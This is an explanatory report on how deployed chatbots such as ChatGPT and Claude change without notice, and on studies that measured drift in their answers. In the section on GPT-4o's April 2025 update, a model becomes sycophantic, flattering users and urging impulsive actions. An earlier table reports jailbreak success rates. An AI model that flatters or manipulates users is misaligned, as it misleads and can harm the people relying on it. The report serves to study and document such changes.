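# Public revision histories for changes in deployed chatbots' answers and behavior

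## What changes when a deployed chatbot changes?

A deployed chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is a service that answers questions over the internet. It uses a large language model, a program that learned the patterns of a huge body of text and writes its replies a fragment at a time. Most people use the chatbot through a website or phone app. Software developers use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send questions and receive answers. In both cases the model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can change the service for everyone at once, without users installing anything and often without their noticing.

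Wikipedia keeps a dated public history of the edits to its articles. Anyone who wants a similar history for chatbot answers must first work out what there is to record, which includes more than the model.

### The parts a question passes through

A user first types a question and picks settings in the app, which providers can change without changing a model. OpenAI lists such changes to ChatGPT in a separate changelog, *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. For example, on August 25, 2026, scheduled tasks became able to react to a new Gmail message.

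A router may select which of several models will answer. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, describing a test of one. When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT could switch to a different model for a single message and then switch back. Routing can also change without any change to the model a user chose. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a smaller model called GPT-5.4 mini became the fallback on March 18, 2026 for paying users who had used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

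The service then puts a system prompt in front of the conversation, which gives the provider's standing instructions on matters such as tone, refusals and current facts. On January 22, 2026, OpenAI edited GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to make the model's default personality more conversational. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) contains three versions of that model's prompt, dated February 5, October 30 and November 9, 2026. The October version has whole rules that the February one lacks, while the November edit mainly updated the names of newer Anthropic models.

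Search and memory add text to the model's input. With search on, the service can fetch web pages and pass them to the model along with the question. With memory on, it adds notes from the user's earlier chats. A provider can replace the search system or change what memory stores. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI adjusted when GPT-4o saves memories and made several other changes.

All this text goes to the model itself, which consists of weights, the numbers set by training. Further training changes them. In October 2025 OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to recognize signs of distress more accurately and point people to crisis resources, but kept the model's name.

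Many models now work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the provider sets how long they spend on it. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened this reasoning time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking because users preferred faster replies. It also shortened a third setting, Extended, by mistake. People who had chosen Extended got less reasoning until OpenAI restored the setting on February 4, while the model's name stayed the same.

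Safety classifiers are smaller programs that scan text for signs of risk. They can check a finished answer or act before the model responds. When a classifier flags a user's message to Claude, Anthropic may send the model a reminder or warning, such as one about cybersecurity. A provider can therefore make a chatbot's answers more cautious by making a classifier more sensitive, without changing the model.

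Changes to the software that connects a chatbot's parts can also affect its behavior. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers, the company fixed a bug on September 25, 2026, three days after it released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The bug affected image encoding, the step that turns a picture into something the model can process, and had degraded both models' understanding of pictures. OpenAI kept the models' names the same after the fix and advised developers who rely on image inputs to rerun their evaluations.

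### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, with an identifier that always refers to that version. For example, a developer who requests gpt-5-2025-08-07 today and again in three months should reach the same version both times. An alias is a model name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot.

OpenAI's *Chat Latest* page describes an alias, chat-latest, whose underlying snapshot the company promises to update regularly. OpenAI tells developers there that snapshots exist so that "performance and behavior remain consistent", but it lists no dated snapshot that they could request instead of the alias. It introduced chat-latest on May 28, 2026, and changed the snapshot behind it on June 24, August 6 and October 7. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of what AI providers disclose about changes, reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek kept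 the name deepseek-chat for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or is an alias. Abraham and Bucknall report that, from the Claude 4.6 generation on, Anthropic documents undated identifiers that refer to fixed snapshots. OpenAI's gpt-5.6 is also undated, but it is an alias that sends requests to gpt-5.6-sol.

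One model name can also mean different things in the chat app and in the API. OpenAI's *Models* lists GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Chat separately and labels the latter as the GPT-5.2 model used in ChatGPT, so a developer who tests plain GPT-5.2 has not tested the version with that label. Changes can also reach the app and the API at different times. When OpenAI improved GPT-4o on March 27, 2025, the new version was available immediately in ChatGPT and through the alias chatgpt-4o-latest, but developers who wanted a dated snapshot had to wait some weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT but kept it in the API.

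A chatbot app and an API could behave differently even if they ran the same weights, because their instructions differ. Anthropic warns on its *System prompts* page that updates to the app's prompts do not apply to the API. A test through the API can therefore miss a change that every app user sees, and a test through the app can miss a change that API users see. Outsiders cannot easily correct for this. Abraham and Bucknall's sample includes seven providers that run both a chatbot and an API, and none of them discloses which dated snapshot is serving the chatbot.

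### Silent updates

Abraham and Bucknall call an update silent when a provider alters a running service in a way that "materially affects" what users get from it and does not tell the public. For scoring, they count a change as disclosed only if the disclosure links it to a specific named version and an effective date. Even a large change, such as a new model, isn't silent if it comes with a dated announcement. An undisclosed adjustment to a safety classifier is silent even if the model's weights stay the same.

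They sort changes into three layers:

- **Model layer:** new weights from further training, from distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) or from quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save computing).
- **System layer:** edits to system prompts, classifiers, search components, tool access, routing rules, the computing budget for each answer, and the tokenizer that cuts text into pieces for the model.
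- **Surface layer:** differences between the chatbot and the API, and the substitution of one model for another in the middle of a session.

Most of the parts a question passes through belong to the system layer, but Abraham and Bucknall read current governance frameworks as focusing mainly on the model layer. The layers overlap a little. The switching that Turley described belongs to the system layer because it is a routing rule, and also to the surface layer because it is a mid-session substitution.

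The definition is unclear about what "materially" covers, since nearly any edit changes some answer for somebody, and about how much a provider has to disclose. On November 5, 2024, OpenAI announced in a single sentence that it had updated GPT-4o mini for certain groups of ChatGPT users. The entry is dated, but it names a model family instead of a snapshot and doesn't describe what changed. Under a strict reading of the definition, the update still counts as silent, even though OpenAI announced it.

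### Why one version gives different answers

Not every changed answer points to a changed chatbot. A language model builds its reply out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token that could come next, converts the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random. The usual conversion is

p_i = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

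where z_i is the score of token i and T is a setting called temperature. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, the names of two politicians, and their scores differ by 2. At T = 1 the model produces the first name 88% of the time and the second 12%. Two people who ask at the same moment then get different names in about 21% of cases, with no update of any kind. At T = 0.5 the split is 98 to 2 and they disagree about 4% of the time. As T approaches zero the higher-scoring name wins every time.

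Some APIs let developers lower the temperature or fix the seed, the number that starts the random draws. Abraham and Bucknall point out that these controls reduce variation within a snapshot but can't guarantee that the same snapshot stays in service. The controls also aren't always available. For example, OpenAI does not allow custom temperatures for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. A pair of screenshots is therefore weak evidence of a change. A careful comparison needs the answer distribution, meaning the range of answers a chatbot gives when asked one question many times and how often each occurs.

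Personalization is another source of variation. Claude users can store preferences about tone and format and let the service draw on past chats, and OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* says that background about users' interests and goals can carry over to newer models. Two people who type the same words may therefore send the model quite different inputs. One person's inputs may also differ from day to day, since Anthropic's prompt includes a placeholder for the current date and time. Search results also vary as websites change and pages move up or down the rankings.

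### Factual and behavioral change

A factual change alters the content of an answer, such as a name, a date or a quantity. A behavioral change alters tone, length, refusals or the willingness to take sides. OpenAI's update to GPT-5.3 Instant on March 16, 2026 was a behavioral change that reduced teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". Willison (2026) found another behavioral change by comparing Anthropic's published prompts in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. The newer prompt lets Claude decline to give a bare yes or no on a contested issue and give a longer answer instead.

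The two kinds of change can overlap, as they do with doses of children's medicine. The February 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 has no rule on these doses. The October prompt has one that applies when someone other than a health professional says a medicine is for a child. Claude should ask for the child's age and weight if it has neither. If search is available, it should find the product's label, check it against an official copy and report the dose it lists. If search is off or finds no label, Claude should not give a number from memory and should refer the parent to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor.

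For example, a parent asks about a medicine in March, with search off, and gets a figure in milligrams, then asks again in November and gets a referral. The content of the answer has changed, but the prompt edit contains no new fact about the medicine and needs no new weights. Anthropic changed whether Claude states a number, which is behavior. With search on, the parent might get a number again, perhaps a different one, because it now comes from a label. A record that files each change under "factual" or "behavioral" would have to put this one under both.

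### Four routes to a new answer

In a hypothetical country X, President A governed until an election in March 2024, and President B took over that April. A user asks a chatbot "Who leads country X?" twice, some months apart, and gets A the first time and B the second. At least four different events could explain the change in answer.

The most obvious change is newer training data. A model's training cutoff is the date at which its training text ends. On January 29, 2025, OpenAI moved GPT-4o's cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024 without changing the model's name. With search off, only the later version could have had text about B's election. OpenAI told users to expect more current answers, especially on cultural and social trends and recent research, but did not list which answers had changed. The same update improved GPT-4o's work with images and mathematics and made it use more emoji,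 so a user could have seen both a factual and a behavioral change in one reply.

A provider can also edit the system prompt, which requires no training. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 states that Donald Trump is the current US president and took office on January 20, 2025. The model's training data should have covered this, since its cutoff is the end of May 2025. According to Willison, Anthropic added the line because the data also included Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election, and the model would otherwise deny that he was president. A later cutoff therefore allows a newer answer but doesn't guarantee it. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, whose cutoff is January 2026. A prompt can also provide information about events missing from the training data. Willison (2026) quotes a passage in the Claude Opus 5 prompt about a US export-control order of June 2026. The passage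 says that Claude "knows about them only from this notice". For country X, adding one sentence to the prompt could change the app's answer from A to B overnight while the API still answers A.

With search on, a chatbot's answer can change even if the provider changes nothing. One search might return an old profile of President A, and a later one might return a news report on President B. The answer also depends on whether the model searches at all. For the 2026 US midterm elections, Anthropic tested whether Claude would run a web search, using more than 200 questions with three variations each. If a model searches for one wording of a question but answers another from memory, it can name different presidents to two users on the same day.

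An answer can also change because the router sends the question to a different model. Suppose a service has a fast model with a 2023 knowledge cutoff and a slower one with a 2025 cutoff. The router might send "Who leads country X?" to the fast model, which names A, and "My family is in X and I'm frightened, who is in charge there now?" to the slower one, which names B. Subscription plans can have the same effect. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, people on the free plan who press Think for a harder question reach GPT-5.6 Luna, a different model from GPT-5.6 Sol. Turley said in September 2025 that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, so a user who suspects that the router changed an answer can at least check.

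## How much have answers been shown to change between versions?

To measure change, researchers ask a service the same questions on different dates and compare the answers. What a difference means depends on what they held fixed. Published studies make three comparisons that later readers often mix up:

- **Two named versions.** The provider has said that the versions differ, so some change is no surprise. The comparison shows how much changes for people who move from one to the other.
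- **One alias at two dates.** The comparison shows what happened to people who kept using the name, whether or not the snapshot behind it changed.
- **One snapshot at two dates.** If the researchers' own set-up stayed the same, a difference larger than chance means that the provider changed something around the model or swapped the model itself.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known study, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered these versions as separate snapshots, as Narayanan and Kapoor noted in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). The study therefore compared two named versions of each model, though later papers cite it as evidence that a model can change while its name stays the same.

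The first version of the paper covered four tasks. The later version of *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* added several more, including an opinion survey and a US medical exam. GPT-4 changed a lot on some tasks and little on others:

| GPT-4's results | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive questions answered directly (100 questions) | 21% | 5% |
| The same questions inside a jailbreak, a prompt meant to defeat the safety training | 78% | 31% |
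| Opinion-survey questions answered (1,506 questions) | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Programs that passed an automatic check as delivered (50 problems) | 52% | 10% |
| Programs that passed once the researchers removed any extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Medical exam questions answered correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |

GPT-3.5 answered more of the sensitive questions in June than in March, 8% compared with 2%, while GPT-4 answered fewer.

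On the medical exam, scores changed much less than the answers did. GPT-4's score fell by about four percentage points while 12.2% of its answers changed, and GPT-3.5's fell by only 0.8 points while 27.9% changed. The June versions corrected some old mistakes but made new ones, and the effects on the score mostly canceled out.

Some of those differences could be chance. Chen and colleagues checked this on the opinion survey for GPT-3.5, which answered almost every question in both months but changed 27% of its opinions. When they ran each version twice, the answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Chance therefore explains only a small part of the 27%. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls these rates the closest published counterpart to a null test, which compares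 an unchanged model with itself. However, they cover only one model and one survey, so they give little indication of how much chance affected the exam results.

### The prime-number result

The result that drew the most attention was a drop in GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers. In the paper's first version, accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. In the later version, it fell from 84% to 51%. Both versions of the paper compared the same two snapshots, but Chen and colleagues first asked about 500 numbers that were all prime, and later added 500 that were not.

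On a test containing only prime numbers, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%, even if neither does any arithmetic. On a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, both score 50%. A change in which answer a model tends to give can therefore look like a sharp drop in its mathematical ability.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that this had happened. They tested the same snapshots on 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. GPT-3.5 switched in the opposite direction. The models often listed the divisors to try, then gave an answer without trying them. Narayanan and Kapoor judged all four snapshots equally bad at the task.

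The revised figures only partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. If GPT-4's scores on the primes did not change, the March version's overall score of 84% means it also got about 70% of the composites right, which is better than guessing. The June version's 51% means it got nearly all the composites right and nearly all the primes wrong, as would a model that always answers "composite". The March discrepancy may come from the choice of numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded any with a factor below 30, so the last digit could not reveal that a number was composite.

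Their wider objection was that a change in behavior is not the same as a loss of capability. A model gets its capabilities from pre-training, a long and expensive first stage that providers do not repeat for an existing model. Fine-tuning, which is cheaper and more frequent, affects which capabilities the model shows in response to a given prompt. An ability that seems to have vanished may return when the prompt is worded slightly differently.

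Another task in the later paper fits this account. The researchers asked the models to count happy numbers, which reach 1 if you keep replacing the number with the sum of its squared digits. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without that instruction, it rose slightly, from 27.0% to 32.0%. The instruction had helped the March version but made little difference to the June one. The test doesn't show whether a different instruction would have helped the June version.

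Scoring rules can exaggerate a change too. Much of the fall in working programs came from formatting marks that GPT-4 had started putting around its code. Once the researchers removed them, the June version did better than the March version. In another test, GPT-4 had to answer yes or no in square brackets. Its success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, largely because the June version capitalized the first letter of its answer.

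In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was "very difficult to say" in general whether the models were improving or declining. His uncertainty does not affect the finding that their answers changed, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept. They point out that a product built on the old behavior can break even if the capability is still there. A public record of answers would therefore have to include such changes, but it could not treat each one as a decline.

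### Later comparisons of named versions

More recent studies compare values and judgments across versions. According to Kaplan, Naser (2026) traced changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models. The study compared named versions, so it covers what happens when people move to a new edition, but not silent changes within one. *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, 2026) used short moral scenarios to test models from six platforms and found mostly stable moral profiles.

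*The Moving Target* compares three successive generations of each of four model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five benchmarks related to trustworthiness, using 36,000 scored answers. The average change from one generation to the next was well above what would be expected from chance. All four families have downloadable weights, which makes them useful for comparison because a provider cannot alter a copy that someone else has downloaded.

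In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) studied bias in hosted models using a simulated investment decision. A model read a startup pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. One group of founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the other had attended the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology. Each test of a model took 5,400 calls.

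Every model favored founders from the elite universities, but newer versions did so in different ways. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.1 funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than the others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. A year later, its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,400 more. Someone relying on the 2025 result would have underestimated how much more often the new model funded elite founders and overestimated the difference in amount.

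Facchini had both an old and a new version from four companies, and the pattern of bias differed between versions at all four. The tests were a year apart for three of the companies, so other changes in the service may have contributed to the differences. Only OpenAI's two models were tested on the same day.

Not every comparison finds much change. Facchini also cites a 2025 study by a different Chen and colleagues, who tested GPT-3.5 for 18 biases in managers' decisions and found its answers largely consistent between an early and a late version.

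### One alias at two dates

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how ChatGPT's models respond to people sliding into delusional or conspiratorial thinking. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns. Graders marked each reply for four harmful behaviors, such as treating a delusion as true, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help.

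The 14 opening messages came from SpiralBench, a benchmark whose developer had already run them through the API in mid-August 2025 under the name gpt-5-chat-latest. Kirgis and colleagues used the same name in early October. The model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior in August, but in October helpful behavior exceeded harmful behavior by a factor of the same order. GPT-4o, which they also tested through an alias at both dates, had barely changed, which makes it less likely that a difference in method caused the reversal.

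The direction of the change is more certain than its size. The study compared only 14 conversations at each date and relied on grades from GPT-5. Human graders also scored the October conversations and found a smaller gap between helpful and harmful behavior than GPT-5 did, at 5.05 and 1.95 on the study's scale.

The cause is also unclear. OpenAI's documentation said that gpt-5-chat-latest pointed to the GPT-5 snapshot then in use in ChatGPT, so developers could expect the model behind it to change. OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to recognize distress in October 2025, which could have contributed, but two tests two months apart cannot confirm that.

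In the same study, human graders gave GPT-4o a harmful-behavior score of 12.70 through the API and 7.40 in the ChatGPT app. ChatGPT-5 scored 1.95 through the API and slightly worse in the app, at 2.26. Testing only the API would therefore have overstated the improvement for app users who moved from GPT-4o to ChatGPT-5.

A provider can also redirect a specific-looking model name to a different model. Facchini reports that from October 8, 2026, Google sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, a substitution that Google documented. In the investment test, the newer model favored elite founders more strongly, with a gap of 0.61 standard deviations between the two groups' average amounts, compared with 0.41 for the older model.

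### Daily questions before two US elections

Testing a chatbot on only two dates can miss when a change happened and whether it lasted. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) questioned 12 models almost every day from July 23 to November 12, 2024. They wrote 573 questions about the candidates, the issues and the voting process, then varied the wording to make more than 12,000. Some variations added a line such as "I am a Democrat" and others asked for an explanation.

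To compare many open-ended answers, the study used software that turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then tracked how far each day's answers were from that model's average over the whole period. This method can show when answers shifted, but the size of the distance has no simple interpretation.

Three abrupt and lasting shifts stood out, on September 3, September 24 and October 2. Only the October shift has a clear explanation. It appeared only in GPT-4o, when OpenAI moved that alias from its May 2024 snapshot to its August 2024 one.

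The September 3 shift affected several Claude and GPT models. It may have come from a change in the researchers' own software, because Cen and colleagues switched to a different Perplexity model that day, and Anthropic and OpenAI are unlikely to have both altered several models on the same day. The researchers had also requested dated snapshots of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, which should not change. They give no cause for the shift.

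The answers also varied from day to day without any lasting shift, even though the researchers had set the temperature to zero to remove randomness. Gemini 1.0 Pro varied more than Claude 3 Haiku.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports scores that several models gave presidential actions and proposed reforms twice a day in the weeks before the November 2026 midterms. For the presidential actions, scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day. Part of that extra difference may come from item order, which the researchers shuffled daily but kept the same for both of a day's runs.

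The scores moved further apart over longer gaps. After 25 days, the scores from Gemini, Claude Sonnet and two settings of Claude Opus differed from their earlier ones by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points. On any single day, those models differed from other models by 0.67 to 0.88 points, except for the two Opus settings, which were closer to each other. For most of these models, political judgments therefore differed more between chatbots than they did over almost a month. Mistral was an exception, as its scores changed by about 1.0 point after what the study describes as a change of system.

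### One snapshot at two dates

Facchini also ran the most careful test of a fixed snapshot, giving gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 the investment test on September 14, 2025, exactly a year later, and again five weeks after that. The prompts were identical, character for character. The third run gives a sense of how much the results vary over a short period.

The preference for elite founders fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations over the year and was 0.38 five weeks later. An advantage for founders with French names fell from 0.30 to zero, then rose to 0.07. Together, the nine effects Facchini measured changed more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). No single effect passed the strictest test, which allows for the small number of founder names and the number of effects examined.

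This is good evidence that the results changed, but it doesn't show why. OpenAI may have altered the software around the model or replaced the model itself. Facchini's software also did not save the model name that the API returned in 2025, so the claim that the first run used the same snapshot relies on the code that sent the requests.

Drift can be hard to tell from instability, as the results for two newer models show. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for elite founders fell from 0.34 to 0.17 standard deviations in five weeks. But it had already risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September run, so Facchini does not count the later fall as drift. Claude Fable 5.1's preference rose from 0.71 to 0.88 over the same five weeks, which passed the strict test. But each model was rerun only once, so even this result is little guide to how much Claude normally varies from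 run to run.

A change can also affect some answers and leave similar ones unchanged. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) split a model's tendency to favor "yes" or "no" into several components and tested a fixed snapshot of the model on moral questions in June and August 2026. Between the two dates, one component halved, another stayed exactly the same, and the model began to refuse two questions about veterinary matters.

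How often the model reasoned before answering had also changed. It did so in 59% of repeats in June, but in every repeat when the researchers later adjusted the settings to recover its June behavior. They concluded that they had created a new test condition instead of reproducing the old one.

The most dramatic result of this kind is one of the least certain. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used gpt-4o-2024-08-06 to judge the work of other AI agents and measured how strongly its judgments shaped the agents' preferences. The effect averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers checked that the procedure and model name were the same and called a silent update the only plausible explanation. But a fault that made every judgment unusable could also produce eight exact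 zeros, so the experiment needs to be repeated independently.

### Factual answers

There is much less evidence about changes in factual answers than about changes in tone, opinions and refusals. In 2023 Chen and colleagues also tested software that used GPT-4 to search Wikipedia passages for answers to complex questions. Its rate of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. Much of the early failure seems to have come from the format of GPT-4's replies. In one example, the March version found that two people were both Democrats, but the software could not read the reply and returned an error.

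*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to tracking factual accuracy over time. It compared GPT models' predictions of a material property with known values over 18 months, ending in December 2025. One model's typical error shifted by nearly half an electronvolt on November 20, 2024. The paper calls the update behind this shift undocumented, although it cites OpenAI for a change of endpoint, the address that receives API requests, on that date. The result covers numerical predictions in one science, and answers about public affairs may not change in the same way.

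Cen and colleagues asked some questions with settled answers, such as the date of the 2024 election, but their analysis over time measured how similar the answers were, not whether they were correct. For example, they quote Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies to a question about the popular vote from before and after September 3. The wording changed enough to register as part of a lasting shift, but the later reply still described Kamala Harris's nomination as unconfirmed, even though the Democrats had nominated her in August.

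They also gave three models access to Google search, which should have made changes in current facts easier to see. But they cut off each reply at 128 tokens, and many of these three models' replies ended before reaching an answer. None of these studies tests successive versions of a chatbot on the same set of changing facts, such as who holds an office, and checks each answer against what was true that day.

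## Which changes went unannounced, and how did they come to light?

Outside tests like Facchini's can show that a service's answers have changed, but they rarely identify the cause. The best evidence about causes comes from the companies that run the services. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, have each publicly explained particular episodes, usually after users complained. Their accounts cover only changes that somebody noticed and the company chose to explain, so they can't show how common silent updates are. Outsiders also have little ability to check these accounts.

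### GPT-4o becomes too agreeable

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, making it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The change came from training. OpenAI refines its models by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that feedback from the buttons can favor agreeable replies. Its early assessment was that the update's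 changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought the changes might have caused the problem in combination, although each had looked beneficial alone.

Before the release, the new version did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the version because of the good results, despite the testers' doubts, and later called that the wrong decision.

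The episode lasted just over a week:

- **April 24–25 (Thursday and Friday):** OpenAI released the update to all users in stages.
- **April 27 (Sunday):** After two days of watching usage and user feedback, OpenAI concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the effect.
- **April 28 (Monday):** OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
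- **April 29 (Tuesday):** The release notes gave sycophancy as the reason for the reversal.
- **May 2 (Friday):** OpenAI published its detailed explanation.

OpenAI did list the update in its *Model Release Notes*. The April 25 entry mentions memory, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made GPT-4o more proactive, but it gave no indication that the model would flatter users. OpenAI later admitted that the notes had contained too little information and that it had not proactively announced the update, because it expected the effects to be fairly subtle.

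The release notes have no entry for Sunday's prompt edit. A user who asked the same question four times could have reached the old version on Wednesday, the new version on Saturday, the new version with a corrective prompt early on Monday, and the old version again the following Wednesday. A history built from the release notes would show only the first and last of these three changes, and a history of the system prompt alone would show the correction but not the training change that made it necessary.

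### Changes that OpenAI disclosed afterward

On June 6, 2025, OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing an o4-mini snapshot it had deployed less than a week earlier. The snapshot was meant to improve the length of the small reasoning model's responses, but OpenAI's automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags.

The *Model Release Notes* have no entry for the deployment, although OpenAI had promised in May to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models. Readers of that page therefore first learned of the snapshot when OpenAI removed it. The removal notice is one sentence long and doesn't give the deployment date, the number of flags or the kind of content involved. Readers can't tell from it whether o4-mini's answers had become harmful or had merely started to trigger a filter more often.

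The January 2026 cuts to GPT-5.2's reasoning time went unexplained for longer. OpenAI made the first cuts on January 10 but didn't disclose them until February 4, when it listed in a single entry the deliberate reductions to the Standard and Light settings, the accidental one to Extended, and a further small cut to Standard made on February 3. In the meantime, it had added other entries to the same page, including the one on January 22 about GPT-5.2 Instant's more conversational personality.

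The mistake affected people who had chosen Extended because they wanted the model to think for longer. They could not easily recognize it, since a faster server can also produce quicker replies. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 Extended thinking webchat has unworkably slow token (4 tps) generation*, a user reported that similar tasks on the Heavy setting had gone from 30 minutes of thinking to between 10 and 15. The user could not tell whether GPT-5.2 was working faster or reasoning less.

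OpenAI did not list Heavy among the changed settings, so the post isn't evidence that users found the Extended mistake. OpenAI has not explained how the mistake came to light. It also gave no figures for the size of any reduction, so researchers cannot correct results they collected through the app during those weeks.

### Faults in the servers behind Claude

A chatbot's answers can also get worse when nobody has decided to change its behavior. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults degraded some of Claude's answers. All three were in the infrastructure that runs the models, and none involved new weights. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, gave Anthropic's account of them:

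- **Routing:** From August 5, Anthropic sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. These were set up for a longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.
- **Corrupted output:** From August 25, a wrong setting on one type of chip sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some computer code contained syntax errors.
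- **Missing tokens:** Claude's software draws each token from a shortlist of likely ones. New code deployed in late August exposed a bug that sometimes left the most likely token off the shortlist.

The missing-token bug could change the substance of an answer. In the earlier example of the two politicians, if the bug dropped the likelier name from the shortlist, only the other would remain. The same prompt could also work on one request and fail on the next. Since December 2024, a workaround for a related fault had been masking the problem. Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround on August 26, 2025, because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

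Users began complaining before Anthropic understood what was wrong. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic disclosed two faults on September 9 and thanked users for the detailed reports that had helped isolate them. The log described the routing fault as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. A fuller account on September 17 added the third fault and the 16% peak. It also revealed that about 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so a fault that was rare across all requests could spoil a user's whole conversation.

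Anthropic's own tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. Willison (2025) noted in *Anthropic* that privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Complaints jumped on August 29, but the company had no clear way to connect them to the server change it had made that day. Each fault produced different symptoms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another.

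The faults would also have been hard to capture in a public record. The models kept their names throughout. A tester who sent Sonnet 4 a set of 200 questions in early August would have had one or two go to the wrong server on average, compared with about 32 during the worst hour. The result would also have depended on where the tester bought access. On Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, which also offers Claude, the routing fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

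Anthropic's repair also changed the service by replacing the approximate method of making the shortlist with an exact one. McAllister warned that developers who had adjusted a related setting might need to adjust it again. A complete history would therefore include entries for both the fault and the repair.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude had got worse, this time mainly in Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) put the cause in the product built around the models, whose weights had not changed. The details come from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which the company published on April 23:

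| Start | What Anthropic changed | What users experienced | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | It lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Shorter waits, but less intelligent work | April 7 |
| March 26 | It tried to clear old reasoning once after an idle hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools | April 10 |
| April 16 | It told Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in a final response | Worse coding | April 20 |

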